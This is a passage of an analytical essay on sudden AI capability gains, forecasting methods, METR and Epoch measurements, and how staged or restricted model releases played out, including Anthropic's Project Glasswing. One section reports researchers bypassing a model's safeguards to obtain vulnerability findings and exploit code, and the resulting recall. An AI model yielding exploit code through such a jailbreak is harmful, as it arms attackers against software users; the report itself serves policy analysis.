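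Abrupt learning also happens within a single training run. In grokking, a network memorises its training examples, fails on new ones for a long time, and then quickly becomes able to solve them. *A Review of Developmental Interpretability in Large Language Models* (2025) notes that researchers have now seen this in large-scale language training, with different abilities appearing at different times. *Emergent Capabilities Arise Randomly from Learning Sparse Attention Patterns* (2026) traced some sudden gains, in models of up to 410 million parameters, to the point when the model learned which earlier words to attend to. The timing varied between runs that differed only in their random start. If many such small jumps happen at different times, average performance can still improve smoothly.

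The public never sees these moments because it gets only the finished model, but they are a problem for developers who test a model partway through training. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026), a review of research on how models work internally, warns that if a small amount of extra training can add an ability, tests of an intermediate version offer limited assurance about the final one. This supports the part of annawang's waiting-period proposal that requires a developer to test the exact checkpoint its staff will use.

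### Gains from reinforcement learning, reasoning and tools

The classic scaling laws describe the first stage of training, on text. Much of the recent progress has come from reinforcement learning, in which a model attempts problems and training strengthens whatever led to good results. Until recently there was no comparable law for it. Khatri, Madaan and colleagues (2025), in *The Art of Scaling Reinforcement Learning Compute for LLMs*, spent more than 400,000 hours of chip time looking for one, and found that the success rate follows an S-shaped curve:

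gain so far = (A − R) / (1 + (M / C)^B)

Here *R* is the success rate at the start, *A* is the ceiling, *C* is the computing power used so far, *M* is the computing power at which the model has made half its total gain, and *B* sets how steep the curve is. The researchers fitted the curve to the first 50,000 chip-hours of a run, and it predicted the next 50,000 very closely.

That is good evidence that developers can, under some conditions, forecast the later part of a run from the earlier part. The test problems came from the same collection as the training problems, the training method had to be stable, and the fit left out the first 1,500 chip-hours, which were too erratic. The forecast also covered only a doubling of computing power. Khatri and colleagues note that OpenAI used more than ten times as much reinforcement learning for its model o3 as for o1, so forecasting a generation ahead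 is much harder.

Some skills can appear suddenly during training. Sun, Cao and colleagues (2025), in *RL Grokking Recipe*, used puzzles from an old game about sorting robots, rewritten in an invented programming language so that no model could have seen the solutions. A model with four billion parameters solved none of the puzzles in one group, even with 128 attempts at each. Ordinary pass-or-fail training failed because the model had no successes to learn from. The researchers then gave it partial credit before switching to pass-or-fail. It solved fewer than 1% of the puzzles for about 450 training steps, and then its success rate suddenly rose to nearly 100%.

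A developer who tested that model at step 400 would have concluded that it couldn't solve the puzzles. *On the Emergence of Implicit Curriculum in RLVR Learning Dynamics* (2026) offers a mathematical explanation. A model masters easier problems first, and if the next level is much harder, it earns almost no reward there for a long time, then improves rapidly once it starts to succeed. If this is right, developers should see smoother progress when they include problems of intermediate difficulty in training. The researchers were testing for the puzzle-solving ability because they were trying to produce it, but they couldn't say when it would appear.

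The side effects of training are harder to anticipate. In *How RL Reshapes LLM Reasoning*, Cheng, Huang and colleagues (2026) trained a Qwen model and a Gemma model on the same 48,000 mathematics problems. Both got better at mathematics, but on many other kinds of task one improved and the other got worse. A company that trains a model to write better software can't assume that the model's ability to break into software will rise by the same amount, and can't rely on tests of a different model to find out.

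Longer reasoning can also produce a big gain without a new round of training on text. In the running-total experiment, DeepSeek-V3 failed at even four steps when it had to answer immediately, while R1, the version trained to reason first, completed more than 100 steps. GPT-5 completed over 2,100.

Tools can have a similar effect after training has ended. Suppose a model is 98% accurate on each of nine steps of a task but only 20% accurate on the tenth, which requires a long calculation. It completes the task about 17% of the time. If a user connects it to a calculator that raises its accuracy on the tenth step to 98%, it completes the task about 82% of the time. A developer who tested the same model without the calculator would have badly underestimated it. So even if a company makes each new model only slightly more capable than the last, users can still discover a large jump in what a model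 can do.

### What a developer can forecast before training ends

Before and during a large training run, developers can forecast the final loss closely and the model's general ability fairly well. They can often forecast a skill that the model partly has, especially if they score each step of a task. They can't reliably predict when the model will gain a skill on which it still scores zero, what abilities it will have that nobody has thought to test, or what people will do with it using tools the developers haven't tried.

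Developers mainly predict a larger model's abilities by training small models and extrapolating, but this often fails for individual tasks. *Scaling Laws Are Unreliable for Downstream Tasks* (Lourie, Hu and Cho, 2025) re-examined 46 tasks from an earlier study and found that only 18 (39%) improved smoothly and predictably as the loss fell. On the others, scores were noisy, fell, showed no trend or rose suddenly. Small changes in the set-up, such as the number of answer options, could turn a clear trend into a messy one. Predictions may improve, since part of the problem is how researchers measure and fit the trends.

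Lourie, Cho and colleagues (2026) found in *Small-Scale Experiments* that scaling laws hold even for models with four million parameters, which train in under an hour on one chip. Earlier researchers missed this because they hadn't tuned their small models carefully enough. No law was visible with only 4 combinations of training settings at each size, and it took 256 to get an accurate one. The team relies on an earlier finding that models with the same loss have the same abilities if they learned from the same data. This lets a developer compare two designs, but not predict what abilities they will have. Companies also change their data from one generation to the next, so the finding may not hold across generations. Small errors still grow as the forecast reaches further, and the largest model in the study had 268 million parameters, less than a six-hundredth of GPT-3's size.

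A more direct approach is to look inside the model for the beginnings of a skill. In *Capability Emergence Can Be Forecast*, Howe (2026) trained 30 small models that differed only in their random starting weights, and tracked when each one formed a simple internal mechanism for looking back at the previous word. This mechanism must form before a model can learn to continue a repeated pattern. The time at which it formed almost perfectly predicted the order in which the models gained that skill, and it typically formed 15% of the training run earlier. The training loss predicted the order just as well, but gave almost no warning.

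Howe then tried to make the method fail by testing it in an artificial language where looking back at the previous word was useful on its own. The simple signal gave a false alarm in all ten models that couldn't learn the larger skill. A stricter signal, which required several parts of the mechanism together, gave none. This is the most promising method for forecasting abrupt skills, but it works only when researchers already know what the skill is built from. They would have to identify the mechanisms behind a skill like planning a cyberattack, which probably draws on a great many at once.

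For now, a forecast can help a company decide what to test for and how soon, but it can't replace testing the finished model, with the tools that users will have, before staff start relying on it. Forecasts are also more accurate for smaller increases in computing power. A company that trains a model with twice the computing power of its last one has much less to guess about than a company that uses ten times as much, even if neither releases its model.

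## How large and how surprising the jumps between AI models have been

The 50% time horizon of OpenAI's public models rose from about 5 minutes with GPT-4, in March 2023, to 2 hours 17 minutes with GPT-5, in August 2025, a 27-fold increase. This would have been a huge jump if no company had released a model in between. But GPT-5's horizon was only 25% longer than that of the best model already on sale, xAI's Grok 4, according to figures in *tdko's Shortform* (tdo, 2025). GPT-5 disappointed many people who had waited more than two years for it, largely because they had been using the intermediate models.

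The table gives METR's estimates for some of the leading models since GPT-4.

| Model | Release | 50% time horizon |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 | March 2023 | 5 minutes |
| o3 | April 2025 | 1 hour 32 minutes |
| Grok 4 | July 2025 | 1 hour 50 minutes |
| GPT-5 | August 2025 | 2 hours 17 minutes |
| GPT-5.1-Codex-Max | November 2025 | 3 hours 57 minutes |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | November 2025 | About 5 hours |
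| GPT-5.2 | December 2025 | 6 hours 34 minutes |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | February 2026 | About 12 hours |

The figures up to GPT-5 come from METR's original tasks, and the later ones from a larger set. Changing the tasks alone lengthened GPT-5.1-Codex-Max's horizon by 37%, from 2 hours 53 minutes on the original set, which is more than GPT-5's lead over Grok 4. The table is therefore good evidence that horizons rose steeply over three years, but poor evidence of how much they rose from one model to the next.

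The rise was also uneven. On the newer tasks, Claude 3 Opus, one of the best models of March 2024, had a horizon of four minutes, the same as GPT-4 a year earlier. Most of the growth came after that.

The Epoch Capabilities Index rose more evenly. Claude 3.5 Sonnet scored 130 in June 2024 and GPT-5 scored 150 fourteen months later, a rise of about 17 points a year. The highest score then rose by about 14 points a year, reaching about 162 by June 2026. The earlier period looks faster because it includes the arrival of reasoning models, which brought a jump in scores as well as a change in how fast they rose.

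### Testing for a jump

In April 2026, Epoch AI fitted eight kinds of curve to four measures of AI progress. The curves ranged from a single straight line, the slowest, to a hyperbola, the fastest, which reaches infinity on a definite date. The shape matters for release policy because, if models are released every two months, each release adds the same amount on a straight line but more than the last on a hyperbola.

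Almost any flexible curve can fit past data, so the researchers scored each one on data not used to fit it. They fitted each curve to the models released up to some date, used it to predict the next six months, and recorded the error. Then they added one more model and repeated this. They also checked whether leaving out any single model would have changed which curve predicted best.

Progress had clearly sped up on three of the four measures: the ECI, METR's time horizon and an index of mathematics tests. Across the three, two straight lines fit the data best, one for reasoning models and one for all other models. The reasoning line was higher and two to three times as steep. Several accelerating curves fit nearly as well on individual measures, so the test doesn't rule out progress that keeps getting faster.

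The fourth measure, WeirdML, showed no acceleration. It gives a model five attempts to submit working code, without outside tools, and Epoch suggests that companies had not trained their models for these conditions. But WeirdML has only about a year of data from before reasoning models, so a real acceleration could have gone undetected. The three measures that sped up focus heavily on programming and mathematics, where a computer can check the answers and reinforcement learning works best.

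"Reasoning models" is also an imprecise name for the cause, because it covers several changes. Within a few months, companies began doing more reinforcement learning, training models to write out their reasoning, and using more computing power for each answer. Epoch can't separate the effects of these changes.

By a rough calculation, capabilities jumped about six points above the old trend when OpenAI released its first reasoning model in September 2024. That is roughly a year of progress at the old rate of about 5 to 7 points a year. Epoch's current trend line, which reaches 169 in December 2026, passes through about 138 in September 2024. Claude 3.5 Sonnet had scored 130 three months earlier, and the old trend would have added only one or two points by September. Users got the whole jump on release, and further steps followed at the new, faster rate.

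### Why the longest tasks are hard to measure

METR's time horizon also grew much faster after 2024, at about tenfold a year compared with threefold before, according to *METR Time Horizons*, a forum post from early 2026. At that rate it doubles about every three and a half months instead of every seven. The post predicted that growth would slow in 2026 or 2027, because companies could increase reinforcement learning very quickly only while it used a small share of their computing power. Once it used a large share, it could grow no faster than the total.

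Some of the acceleration may come from measuring tasks by how long they take people. Fithian reanalysed 228 tasks and 26 models and found that tasks that take a person 2 minutes were almost as hard for AI as tasks that take 30 minutes. The best models crossed that range in 2024 and early 2025, so their horizons rose sharply without a matching gain in ability. This can't explain the acceleration in the ECI or the mathematics index, which don't use human working time.

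A different problem above about 16 hours is that METR (2026) had few long tasks and little data on how long people need for them. When it enlarged its task set in January, it had measured human times for only 5 of its 31 long tasks and relied on estimates for the rest. Measuring these times properly would mean paying skilled professionals to spend days or weeks on each task, and some would fail. ErnestScribbler found that taking failed human attempts into account raises models' horizons by 28 to 47%.

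Having few tasks also makes the results noisy. A model with a 50% chance on each of ten independent tasks could easily pass anywhere from two to eight of them. *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)* (Cotra, 2026) reports a horizon of about 12 hours for Claude Opus 4.6, with a 95% confidence interval of 5.3 to 66 hours. The estimate is nearly double the 6 hours 34 minutes that GPT-5.2 had managed two months before, but the interval is wide enough that Opus 4.6 may have been no better. METR had first estimated 14.5 hours for Opus 4.6, before it corrected a statistical mistake in March.

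In November, METR added tasks that take people far longer than any in the original set. Newsroom America reports that some abilities are still growing exponentially, and that the original plot showed a doubling every four months. Models do worse on tasks that need judgment, and fell short of people when METR had them score philosophical arguments. Kinniment and colleagues say in their title that capabilities are improving rapidly and getting harder to measure. Jumps are hard to spot because the uncertainty is greatest for the newest models.

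### Claude Mythos Preview

The best-documented capability jump since reasoning models is Claude Mythos Preview, which Anthropic announced on 7 April 2026 and released only to selected partners. On AECI, Anthropic's version of the index, the company's best models had been following a linear trend of about 13.6 points a year. Mythos Preview scored about 5.8 points above that trend, which put it about five months ahead (5.8 / 13.6 ≈ 0.43 years).

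Other figures for the same model sound far more dramatic. Forecasting AI Futures' *Over Eight Months of Progress in Two* takes its title from one of them. Anthropic had fitted one line to the models before a chosen date and a steeper line to those after it, and the ratio of the slopes depends heavily on that date:

| Where the steeper line starts | Slope before | Slope after | Speed-up |
|---|---|---|---|
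| Claude Opus 4.5, November 2025 | 15.5 points a year | 28.8 | 1.86 times |
| Claude Opus 4.6, February 2026 | 15.7 points a year | 67.4 | 4.28 times |

Both of the steeper lines imply a gain of about 11 points by the time of Mythos Preview, one over nearly four and a half months and the other over two months. If the steeper line had started a week before the announcement, it would have shown an enormous but meaningless speed-up. A ratio of slopes is useful when progress continues at the new rate for a while. For a single model, the distance from the old line is a better measure because it doesn't depend on when an analyst decides the new period began.

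The blogger also projected the steep line forward. He or she multiplied two months by 4.28 to get 8.6 months of progress, converted that into a time horizon of 87 hours, and supposed that horizons then doubled every month. At that rate, by the end of 2026 AI would be doing tasks that take a person more than five years. The blogger called this unlikely and thought Mythos Preview was probably an outlier. The 87-hour figure is also doubtful, because the blogger had read a gain of only about 8 points off Anthropic's plot. At five points per doubling, that gain would raise Opus 4.6's time horizon from 12 hours to about 36. Mythos Preview completed two of three research tasks that would take an expert more than 40 hours, which is compatible with either figure.

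### What caused the jump

Anthropic said the gains it could identify were "confidently attributable to human research, not AI assistance". It had interviewed the people responsible, who said the models available at the time had not helped much. It told outside reviewers more but published nothing further, because the details would be useful to competitors.

The model's size probably mattered too. According to leaked information, Mythos Preview belonged to a new tier of models, larger than the Opus series. The AI researcher Ryan Greenblatt guessed that Anthropic used about 10^27 calculations to train it. That would be roughly on the industry's long-run trend, though possibly well above Anthropic's own. If a larger training run caused the jump, it may be a one-off, since a company can't move up a tier every two months.

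Ramez Naam doubts that the jump was so large. Naam used a Claude model to convert Mythos Preview's score to the public ECI scale, where it looked much less impressive. Forecasting AI Futures had not verified the conversion and noticed that one older model's score didn't match the published one, so the conversion may contain errors. The concern is still reasonable, because AECI includes Anthropic's internal benchmarks, and a company may improve fastest on the tests its staff look at every day. This bias could exaggerate Anthropic's lead over its rivals. It explains less well why one Claude model did so much better than the previous one, unless Anthropic suddenly began training harder for those tests.

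Claude Opus 4.7 came out nine days after the Mythos announcement and scored only about 1 point above the earlier trend line, within the margin of error. That score could not show whether Anthropic's progress had sped up, because Opus 4.7 was not the company's best model and Mythos Preview had arrived too recently to help much with its development. But Opus 4.7 was the model most customers could use, so they saw an ordinary release, while Anthropic and its partners saw a jump equal to five months of progress.

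A model held back for five months would match the old trend by the time it was released, so a forecaster would no longer call it a jump. But it would still be a step up from what the public had been using.

### Five months overall, perhaps years in one field

AI Impacts required ten years of progress for even a moderate jump in a past technology, about 24 times as much as five months. But AI improves so quickly that five months is a lot. A gain of 5.8 index points, at five points per doubling, makes the time horizon about 2.2 times as long.

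A general index can also hide a much larger jump in one field. Suppose it gave equal weight to ten fields, and a new model was 4 points ahead of the trend in nine of them and 22 points ahead in hacking. The average lead would be only 5.8 points, though in hacking the model would be more than a year and a half ahead of the trend. This is only an illustration, because ECI isn't a simple average and AECI doesn't come with separate scores for each field.

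Even if a model improves equally in every field, its scores can rise very unevenly, because ECI relates capability to scores through S-shaped curves. Suppose a set of break-in tasks has a difficulty of 161 and a steepness of 0.3 (an invented figure). A model at 155.2 would succeed at 15% of them, and a model 5.8 points better would succeed at half. On an easier benchmark, with a difficulty of 140, the same gain would barely raise the score, from 99.0% to 99.8%.

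A developer could truthfully report that its new model was only a few months ahead of trend, while the people defending hospital networks faced something entirely new to them. The fear about Mythos Preview centred on cybersecurity, where a task often succeeds only if every step does. Test results in dangerous fields are more useful for release decisions than a model's place on a general index.

### METR's assessment of Anthropic

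In August 2026 Anthropic let METR examine whether the company's progress had sped up. METR had the equivalent of about two and a half full-time people on the work for eleven weeks and interviewed about fifteen employees, according to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026). The team saw benchmark scores for unreleased models but did not try the models.

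The estimate that AECI scores had risen 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as before has a 95% confidence interval of 1.5 to 2.8. If the central estimate is right, Anthropic had made about as much progress in one year as it would have made in two at its old rate.

The interval understates the uncertainty in the estimate. Brinsa (2026), in *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted*, explains that it accounts for uncertainty in each model's score but not for the choices METR made in its analysis. Under other assumptions about how difficulty varies between tasks, the estimate ranged from 1.1 (almost no speed-up) to 2.9, and most of these alternatives fitted the data about equally well. Most of METR's team judged the figure to be about 2 overall, and said they would not be surprised by 1.3 or 3.

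That judgment rests largely on evidence that METR saw but Anthropic redacted, on the grounds that the details could help other developers make faster progress. The redacted evidence includes estimates of how fast Anthropic's algorithms are improving and its forecasts for a future model. Some of it could be interpreted in several ways, so publishing it might not have settled the disagreement.

METR guesses that AI's help with research accounts for about 80% of the current acceleration. It is confident that faster growth in training computing power does not explain the acceleration, and thinks other factors probably played a large part in late 2025. One researcher told METR that people used to skip some experiments because each idea took a day or two to program, and that they now try far more experiments. Another thought hiring was probably the biggest factor.

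In April, Anthropic staff said Mythos Preview made them about four times as productive, and the company calculated that this figure would have to reach roughly 40 before overall progress doubled. In October, staff put the figure at only 12, yet METR judged that progress had about doubled, mostly because of AI. Either Anthropic's April formula was too pessimistic or people judge their own productivity poorly, and probably both are true.

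The public also learned about the speed-up late. In August, Anthropic's public risk report put the speed-up from AI at less than twofold. Brinsa reports that in the private version, Anthropic's central estimate was just below twofold and it considered a higher figure plausible. METR calculated a speed-up of 1.97 times from one of the private indicators. In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR agreed that the catastrophic risk from Anthropic's mid-July models was low, but thought the models might already have crossed the company's early-warning threshold.

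### A steeper slope or a jump

Whether Mythos Preview was a one-time jump or part of a speed-up affects how far above the old trend line Anthropic's later models should be. The table compares three accounts, using the old rate of 13.6 points a year. In the accounts that include a jump, it happens in late February 2026, when Anthropic's staff got an early version of the model.

| Account | Points above the old line, September 2026 | September 2027 |
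|---|---|---|
| A jump of 5.8, then the old rate | 5.8 | 5.8 |
| A jump of 5.8, then 1.63 times the old rate | About 11 | About 19 |
| No jump, but 1.9 times the old rate from October 2025 | About 12 | About 24 |

The middle row uses dprkay's slope. By September 2026 it is within a point or so of METR's account, too close to tell the two apart with a handful of noisy scores. After another year of models, they would differ by about five points. The account with only a jump falls well behind by September 2026, and the internal models on METR's chart are evidence against it. Mowshowitz notes that the latest internal models raised Anthropic's own estimate of the acceleration from about 1.7 to 1.9.

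When METR includes models from all developers, the speed-up is only 1.4 times, a figure that *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* (Lorica, 2026) also reports. To explain the difference, METR suggests that Anthropic's earlier scores may have been too low, which would exaggerate how much it has sped up since, or that its models may be less tuned to benchmarks than those of its rivals.

A third possibility is that OpenAI and Anthropic each sped up once, for the same reason, but Anthropic did so a year later. In *nostalgebraist's Shortform*, a running thread begun in 2024, a forum user points out that OpenAI's progress on the ordinary ECI doubled in speed in 2024, when it introduced reasoning models, while Anthropic's didn't double in speed until late 2025. If so, AI's help with programming would have had little to do with either speed-up, since coding agents weren't good enough in 2024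 and nobody credited them with OpenAI's.

The explanation that reasoning training caused the acceleration fits the public record rather well. The best ECI score from any company rose in a straight line from September 2024 to June 2026, with no sign of a second acceleration. This explanation is also reassuring because a company can adopt reasoning training only once, whereas if AI's help is the cause, every better model could speed up progress again.

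The main evidence against the simpler explanation is METR's judgment that AI now accounts for most of the speed-up, but the public can't check METR's reasons. Better training methods could also have started the acceleration, with AI research assistants later keeping it going. METR itself thinks that something other than AI caused much of the speed-up in late 2025. I give METR's view more weight than a reading of public scores alone, since its staff saw both the scores and the redacted evidence, but not enough to dismiss the simpler explanation.

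A lasting increase in the pace of progress is a bigger problem for release policy than a one-time jump. When a model arrives five months early, a company can return to the earlier schedule by studying it for an extra five months, but faster progress requires more frequent reviews for as long as it lasts.

### Forecasts and outcomes

People can also be surprised by a model that is exactly on trend if they expected something else, as happened with GPT-5. In *My AGI timeline updates from GPT-5 (and 2025 so far)* (ryan_greenblatt, 2025), Greenblatt recalls finding the arguments for very fast progress in 2025 reasonably compelling. Those arguments implied that models might have a time horizon of 8 hours by August, but GPT-5's was a little over 2 hours. Greenblatt found that horizons had been doubling every 135 days that year, compared with 185 in 2024 and about 210 over the longer run. Progress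 was somewhat faster than before but without any very large jumps, even though companies had greatly increased reinforcement learning and several had done training runs much bigger than GPT-4's.

Progress also fell short of the scenario *AI 2027*, published in April 2025. A commenter on tdo's thread pointed out that in the scenario, the best model scores 85% on SWE-bench, a test of fixing real software bugs, by the end of August. The record was about 64% when the scenario came out and 75% after GPT-5, so models had made about half the expected gain. Another commenter noted that the scenario's accelerating curve implied a horizon of 4 hours at 80% reliability by the end of 2025. GPT-5's was 25 minutes, and the commenter did not expect any model to reach eight times that in 2025. No model did, and GPT-5.2 reached 55 minutes in December.

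The same commenter overestimated GPT-5, expecting it to be the biggest release of the year. Within four months, Claude Opus 4.5 and then GPT-5.2 had lengthened the record by far more than GPT-5 did.

Forecasts made after that disappointing summer were mostly too low. On 14 January 2026, Ajeya Cotra predicted that the best 50% time horizon at the end of the year would be about 24 hours, with an 80% chance that it would be below roughly 40 hours. The long-run trend implied a little under 20 hours, but Cotra chose a higher figure in case the recent faster growth was real. Opus 4.6 came out three weeks later with a time horizon of about 12 hours. If horizons doubled every four months from there, they would pass 24 hours in June and reach nearly 80 hours by the end of December. By early March, Cotra had concluded that the forecast was much too conservative.

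Forecasts of how much AI would speed up research were less accurate. Mowshowitz reports that Greenblatt had expected AI to speed up progress by a factor of only 1.15 to 1.3 in 2026, and that METR's own team had not expected a substantial acceleration. The AI Futures Project, which had overestimated the pace of progress in 2025, put the chance of what METR found at less than 4%.

| Forecast | What happened | Error |
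|---|---|---|
| An 8-hour horizon by August 2025, the fast case Greenblatt considered | 2 hours 17 minutes; about 12 hours in February 2026 | Too fast |
| 85% on SWE-bench by the end of August 2025, *AI 2027* | 75% | Too fast |
| An 80%-reliability horizon of 4 hours by the end of 2025, *AI 2027* | 55 minutes | Too fast |
| A 24-hour horizon at the end of 2026, Cotra's median | About 12 hours by February | Too slow |
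| AI speeds up progress 1.15 to 1.3 times in 2026, Greenblatt | About twice as fast at Anthropic, mostly because of AI | Too slow |

The errors in 2026 were in the opposite direction from those in 2025. These are only a few forecasts by people who follow AI very closely, and several of them had just been caught by surprise. Earlier forecasts tended to predict slower progress than actually occurred. For instance, AI reached gold-medal standard at the Mathematical Olympiad in 2025, sooner than Christiano's 2021 odds had implied.

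Extending the recent trend would have predicted Opus 4.6's time horizon fairly well. Starting from GPT-5's 2 hours 17 minutes and doubling every 135 days gives almost 6 hours by early February 2026. That is half the estimate for Opus 4.6 but inside its confidence interval, and part of the difference comes from METR's change of tasks.

In calendar time, the forecasts of time horizons were off by about half a year. A model passed an 8-hour time horizon six months later than in Greenblatt's fast case, and at a four-month doubling time, the 24-hour horizon Cotra forecast would have come six months early. The Mythos jump was also about half a year. That is an acceptable error in a forecast about a new technology, but it is at least twice as long as the 60 to 90 days that Amodei wants companies to wait before using a new model for research.

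## What happened after sudden, staged and restricted releases

Companies have released AI models in enough different ways to compare what followed, but the comparison is far from a controlled experiment. Companies choose a release style to suit the model, and they tend to restrict models they consider dangerous. More trouble after restricted releases would therefore not show that restriction causes trouble, just as deaths in intensive care don't show that intensive care kills. The cases are still worth examining, partly because the public often had to adjust to something other than the model's ability.

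### Three sudden releases

ChatGPT, which OpenAI launched on 30 November 2022, had a sudden effect on the public but was not much of a technical advance. Its model came from the GPT-3.5 series, and developers had been paying to use closely related models for months. OpenAI trained the model for conversation and offered it in a free chat window, and a million people signed up within five days.

New York City's public schools, the largest school system in America, blocked ChatGPT on their networks in early January 2023 and dropped the ban in May, about five and a half months after the chatbot's launch. That is quick for a public body, but allowing a chatbot is much easier than redesigning coursework around it. The harm is harder to measure, because teachers can't tell how much homework a chatbot wrote. As a result, nobody has a reliable count of cheating before and after the launch.

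Before ChatGPT, OpenAI had released GPT-2 in stages and sold access to GPT-3 from 2020. Schools seem to have learned almost nothing from either, because hardly any pupils used them. This weakens the argument that gradual releases give society practice. People get practice only from models they use, and a free, convenient product can introduce them to several years of progress in a week.

DeepSeek, a Chinese company, released the open-weight reasoning model R1 on 20 January 2025. A week later Nvidia, the leading maker of AI chips, lost 17% of its market value, nearly $600 billion, in one day. Yet R1 was not the most capable model available. Raschka (2026), in *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?*, put it 130 days behind the best public closed models at launch. OpenAI had released its first reasoning model exactly 130 days before R1, on 12 September 2024.

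By the definition used here, R1's release jump was zero, so investors were reacting to other things. Epoch AI's *Open-weight models* describes R1 as a rival to OpenAI's o1 at a thirtieth of the cost, and anyone could download it. If good models were that cheap, companies might need fewer chips. They went on to buy far more, and Nvidia's shares had recovered by the summer. The fall in Nvidia's shares is evidence that investors were surprised, but it is poor evidence that the release harmed the public, because share prices reflect expected profits.

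When OpenAI launched GPT-5 in August 2025, it removed GPT-4o and other older models from ChatGPT the same day. The removal set off the largest user backlash in the company's history, according to Platformer's *My dinner with Altman*. Some users had grown attached to GPT-4o and found GPT-5 cold. *Sam Altman admits OpenAI ‘totally screwed up’ its GPT-5 launch* (Roytburg, 2025) reports that one user wrote on Reddit about losing their only friend overnight.

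OpenAI brought GPT-4o back within days. According to Roytburg, Altman said the company had learned a lesson from switching so many users to a new model at once. Altman said "way under" 1% of users had unhealthy attachments. ChatGPT had about 700 million weekly users, so even a tenth of 1% would be 700,000 people.

Keeping the old model available for a few months would probably have prevented the backlash against GPT-5. A smaller step in ability probably would not have prevented it, because GPT-5 was only a modest improvement on the best models already on sale. Businesses, which could choose when to switch, reacted differently. According to Platformer, Altman told reporters that revenue from OpenAI's programming interface roughly doubled in the first 48 hours.

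Altman also said that OpenAI had better models than GPT-5 but lacked the computing capacity to offer them. A company's internal models can therefore get ahead of its public ones without any decision about safety, because they take too much computing power to run for everyone.

### What Mythos Preview's partners found and fixed

Claude Mythos Preview is the best test so far of a restricted release. Anthropic announced it on 7 April 2026 and gave it to about 50 organisations through Project Glasswing. The aim was to give the software industry time to prepare, according to Willison (2026) in *Anthropic’s Project Glasswing—restricting Claude Mythos to security researchers—sounds necessary to me*. The model had already found serious flaws in every major operating system and web browser.

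After a month, the partners had found more than ten thousand flaws of high or critical severity in their own software, according to Anthropic's *Project Glasswing* (2026). The internet company Cloudflare found 2,000 bugs, 400 of them serious. Mozilla found and fixed 271 flaws in version 150 of its Firefox browser, more than ten times as many as it had found in version 148 with Claude Opus 4.6. Mozilla's results are the closest to a controlled comparison because the same organisation searched nearly the same program with two models, although it may also have searched harder the second time.

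Anthropic also scanned more than 1,000 open-source projects, whose code anyone can use and volunteers often maintain. Far fewer of the flaws in those projects got fixed.

| Stage reached by 22 May 2026 | Number of flaws |
|---|---|
| Mythos Preview rated them serious | 6,202 |
| People checked them | 1,752 |
| The checks confirmed a real flaw | 1,587 |
| The checks confirmed a real and serious flaw | 1,094 |
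| Anthropic reported them to maintainers as serious | About 530 |
| Maintainers fixed them | 75 |

The 530 reported flaws include 175 that nobody had checked, because some maintainers asked for reports straight away. If the unchecked flaws are confirmed as serious at the same rate as the checked ones, Mythos Preview had found nearly 3,900 serious flaws in open-source software, and maintainers had fixed fewer than 2% of them.

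The count of fixes was low partly because Anthropic made it early. Maintainers usually get 90 days before anyone publishes a flaw, and a serious one took two weeks to fix on average. Anthropic may also have missed some unannounced fixes. But several maintainers said they were overloaded, and some asked Anthropic to send reports more slowly. In early June, Cloud Security Alliance's *Project Glasswing* (2026) still counted only 97 fixes for 1,596 reported flaws.

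Claude Opus 4.7, a public model, did better on this measure. Businesses used it to fix more than 2,100 flaws in three weeks, because they were working on their own code and didn't have to persuade a volunteer. So the number of fixes depended more on who was responsible for the code than on how good the model was. In the earlier model of gaps and defences, holding back a release was worthwhile only if defences improved at least five-sixths as fast during the wait as they would afterwards. Mozilla's defences may well have improved that fast, but the volunteers' almost certainly didn't.

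On 2 June Anthropic added about 150 organisations to Project Glasswing, bringing the total to about 200, according to its *Expanding Project Glasswing* (2026). The new partners are in more than 15 countries and include suppliers of power, water and healthcare. Anthropic thinks hundreds of thousands of organisations, researchers and maintainers will probably need such tools. But it estimates that, for most of the new partners, an attack on just one could affect over 100 million people. A hospital that doesn't write software still gets no protection from a fix until someone installs it.

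The partners' lead over everyone else may also have been smaller than it looked. The UK's AI Security Institute (AISI) tests models for hacking ability. Its *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?* attributes some of the largest jumps AISI had ever seen to Mythos Preview and OpenAI's GPT-5.5, both in April 2026. GPT-5.5 was publicly available by June. AISI doesn't say the two models were equally good, and Anthropic was still predicting that many rivals would need six to twelve months to catch up.

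### Why Fable 5 disappeared for 18 days

The public got a comparable model, Claude Fable 5, on 9 June, nine weeks after the Mythos announcement. It is the same underlying model as Mythos 5, the successor to Mythos Preview, but has stricter safeguards. When its classifiers detect a request about cybersecurity, biology or chemistry, or an attempt to copy the model's abilities, the older Claude Opus 4.8 answers instead. According to Anthropic's *Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5* (2026), this happened in fewer than 5% of sessions. In effect, Anthropic staged the release by subject, giving programmers and lawyers the new model in June while letting defenders keep their head start in hacking.

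Three days later the US government barred foreign nationals, including Anthropic's own employees, from using either model. Anthropic had no reliable way to check users' nationality, so it switched both models off for everyone.

The government had learned of a report by Amazon researchers who had bypassed Fable's safeguards. They had got the model to identify several software flaws and, in one case, to write code showing how to exploit the flaw. Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) reports that weaker models could find the same flaws, and that every model Anthropic tested could produce the same exploit, including the small Claude Haiku 4.5. If so, the jailbreak gave attackers nothing they couldn't have got from other models.

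Anthropic had a commercial interest in that conclusion, but the government lifted the controls on 30 June after its own testers reviewed the safeguards. Tom's Hardware reports that the fix was a single new filter aimed at the technique Amazon had found. The filter blocks that technique more than 99% of the time, but it also blocks harmless programming requests more often. Fable returned on 1 July.

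Neither side has pointed to any damage from the jailbreak, so the episode isn't evidence either way on whether Fable's release was too sudden. It does show that a company can withdraw an online model within hours, and that a recall can hurt defenders. Glasswing partners also lost access to Mythos 5, and some American organisations had to wait two weeks for permission to use it again, although the order didn't apply to Mythos Preview.

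Anthropic accepted that governments should be able to block unsafe releases, but objected to how the US government did it. In its *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026), Anthropic argued that recalling a model over one narrow jailbreak would, if applied to everyone, stop essentially all new releases. The objection is strong if, as Anthropic suspects, nobody can yet make a model that resists every jailbreak. Anthropic has since proposed judging a jailbreak by how much ability it adds beyond existing tools, how many kinds of attack it helps with, and how easily people can find and use it. The Amazon technique would score very low on the first measure.

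### How long a head start lasts

A restricted release gives defenders an advantage only until attackers have a similarly capable model that nobody can monitor or switch off. This would most likely be an open-weight model. The lag of open-weight models is how long they take to match a closed model's abilities.

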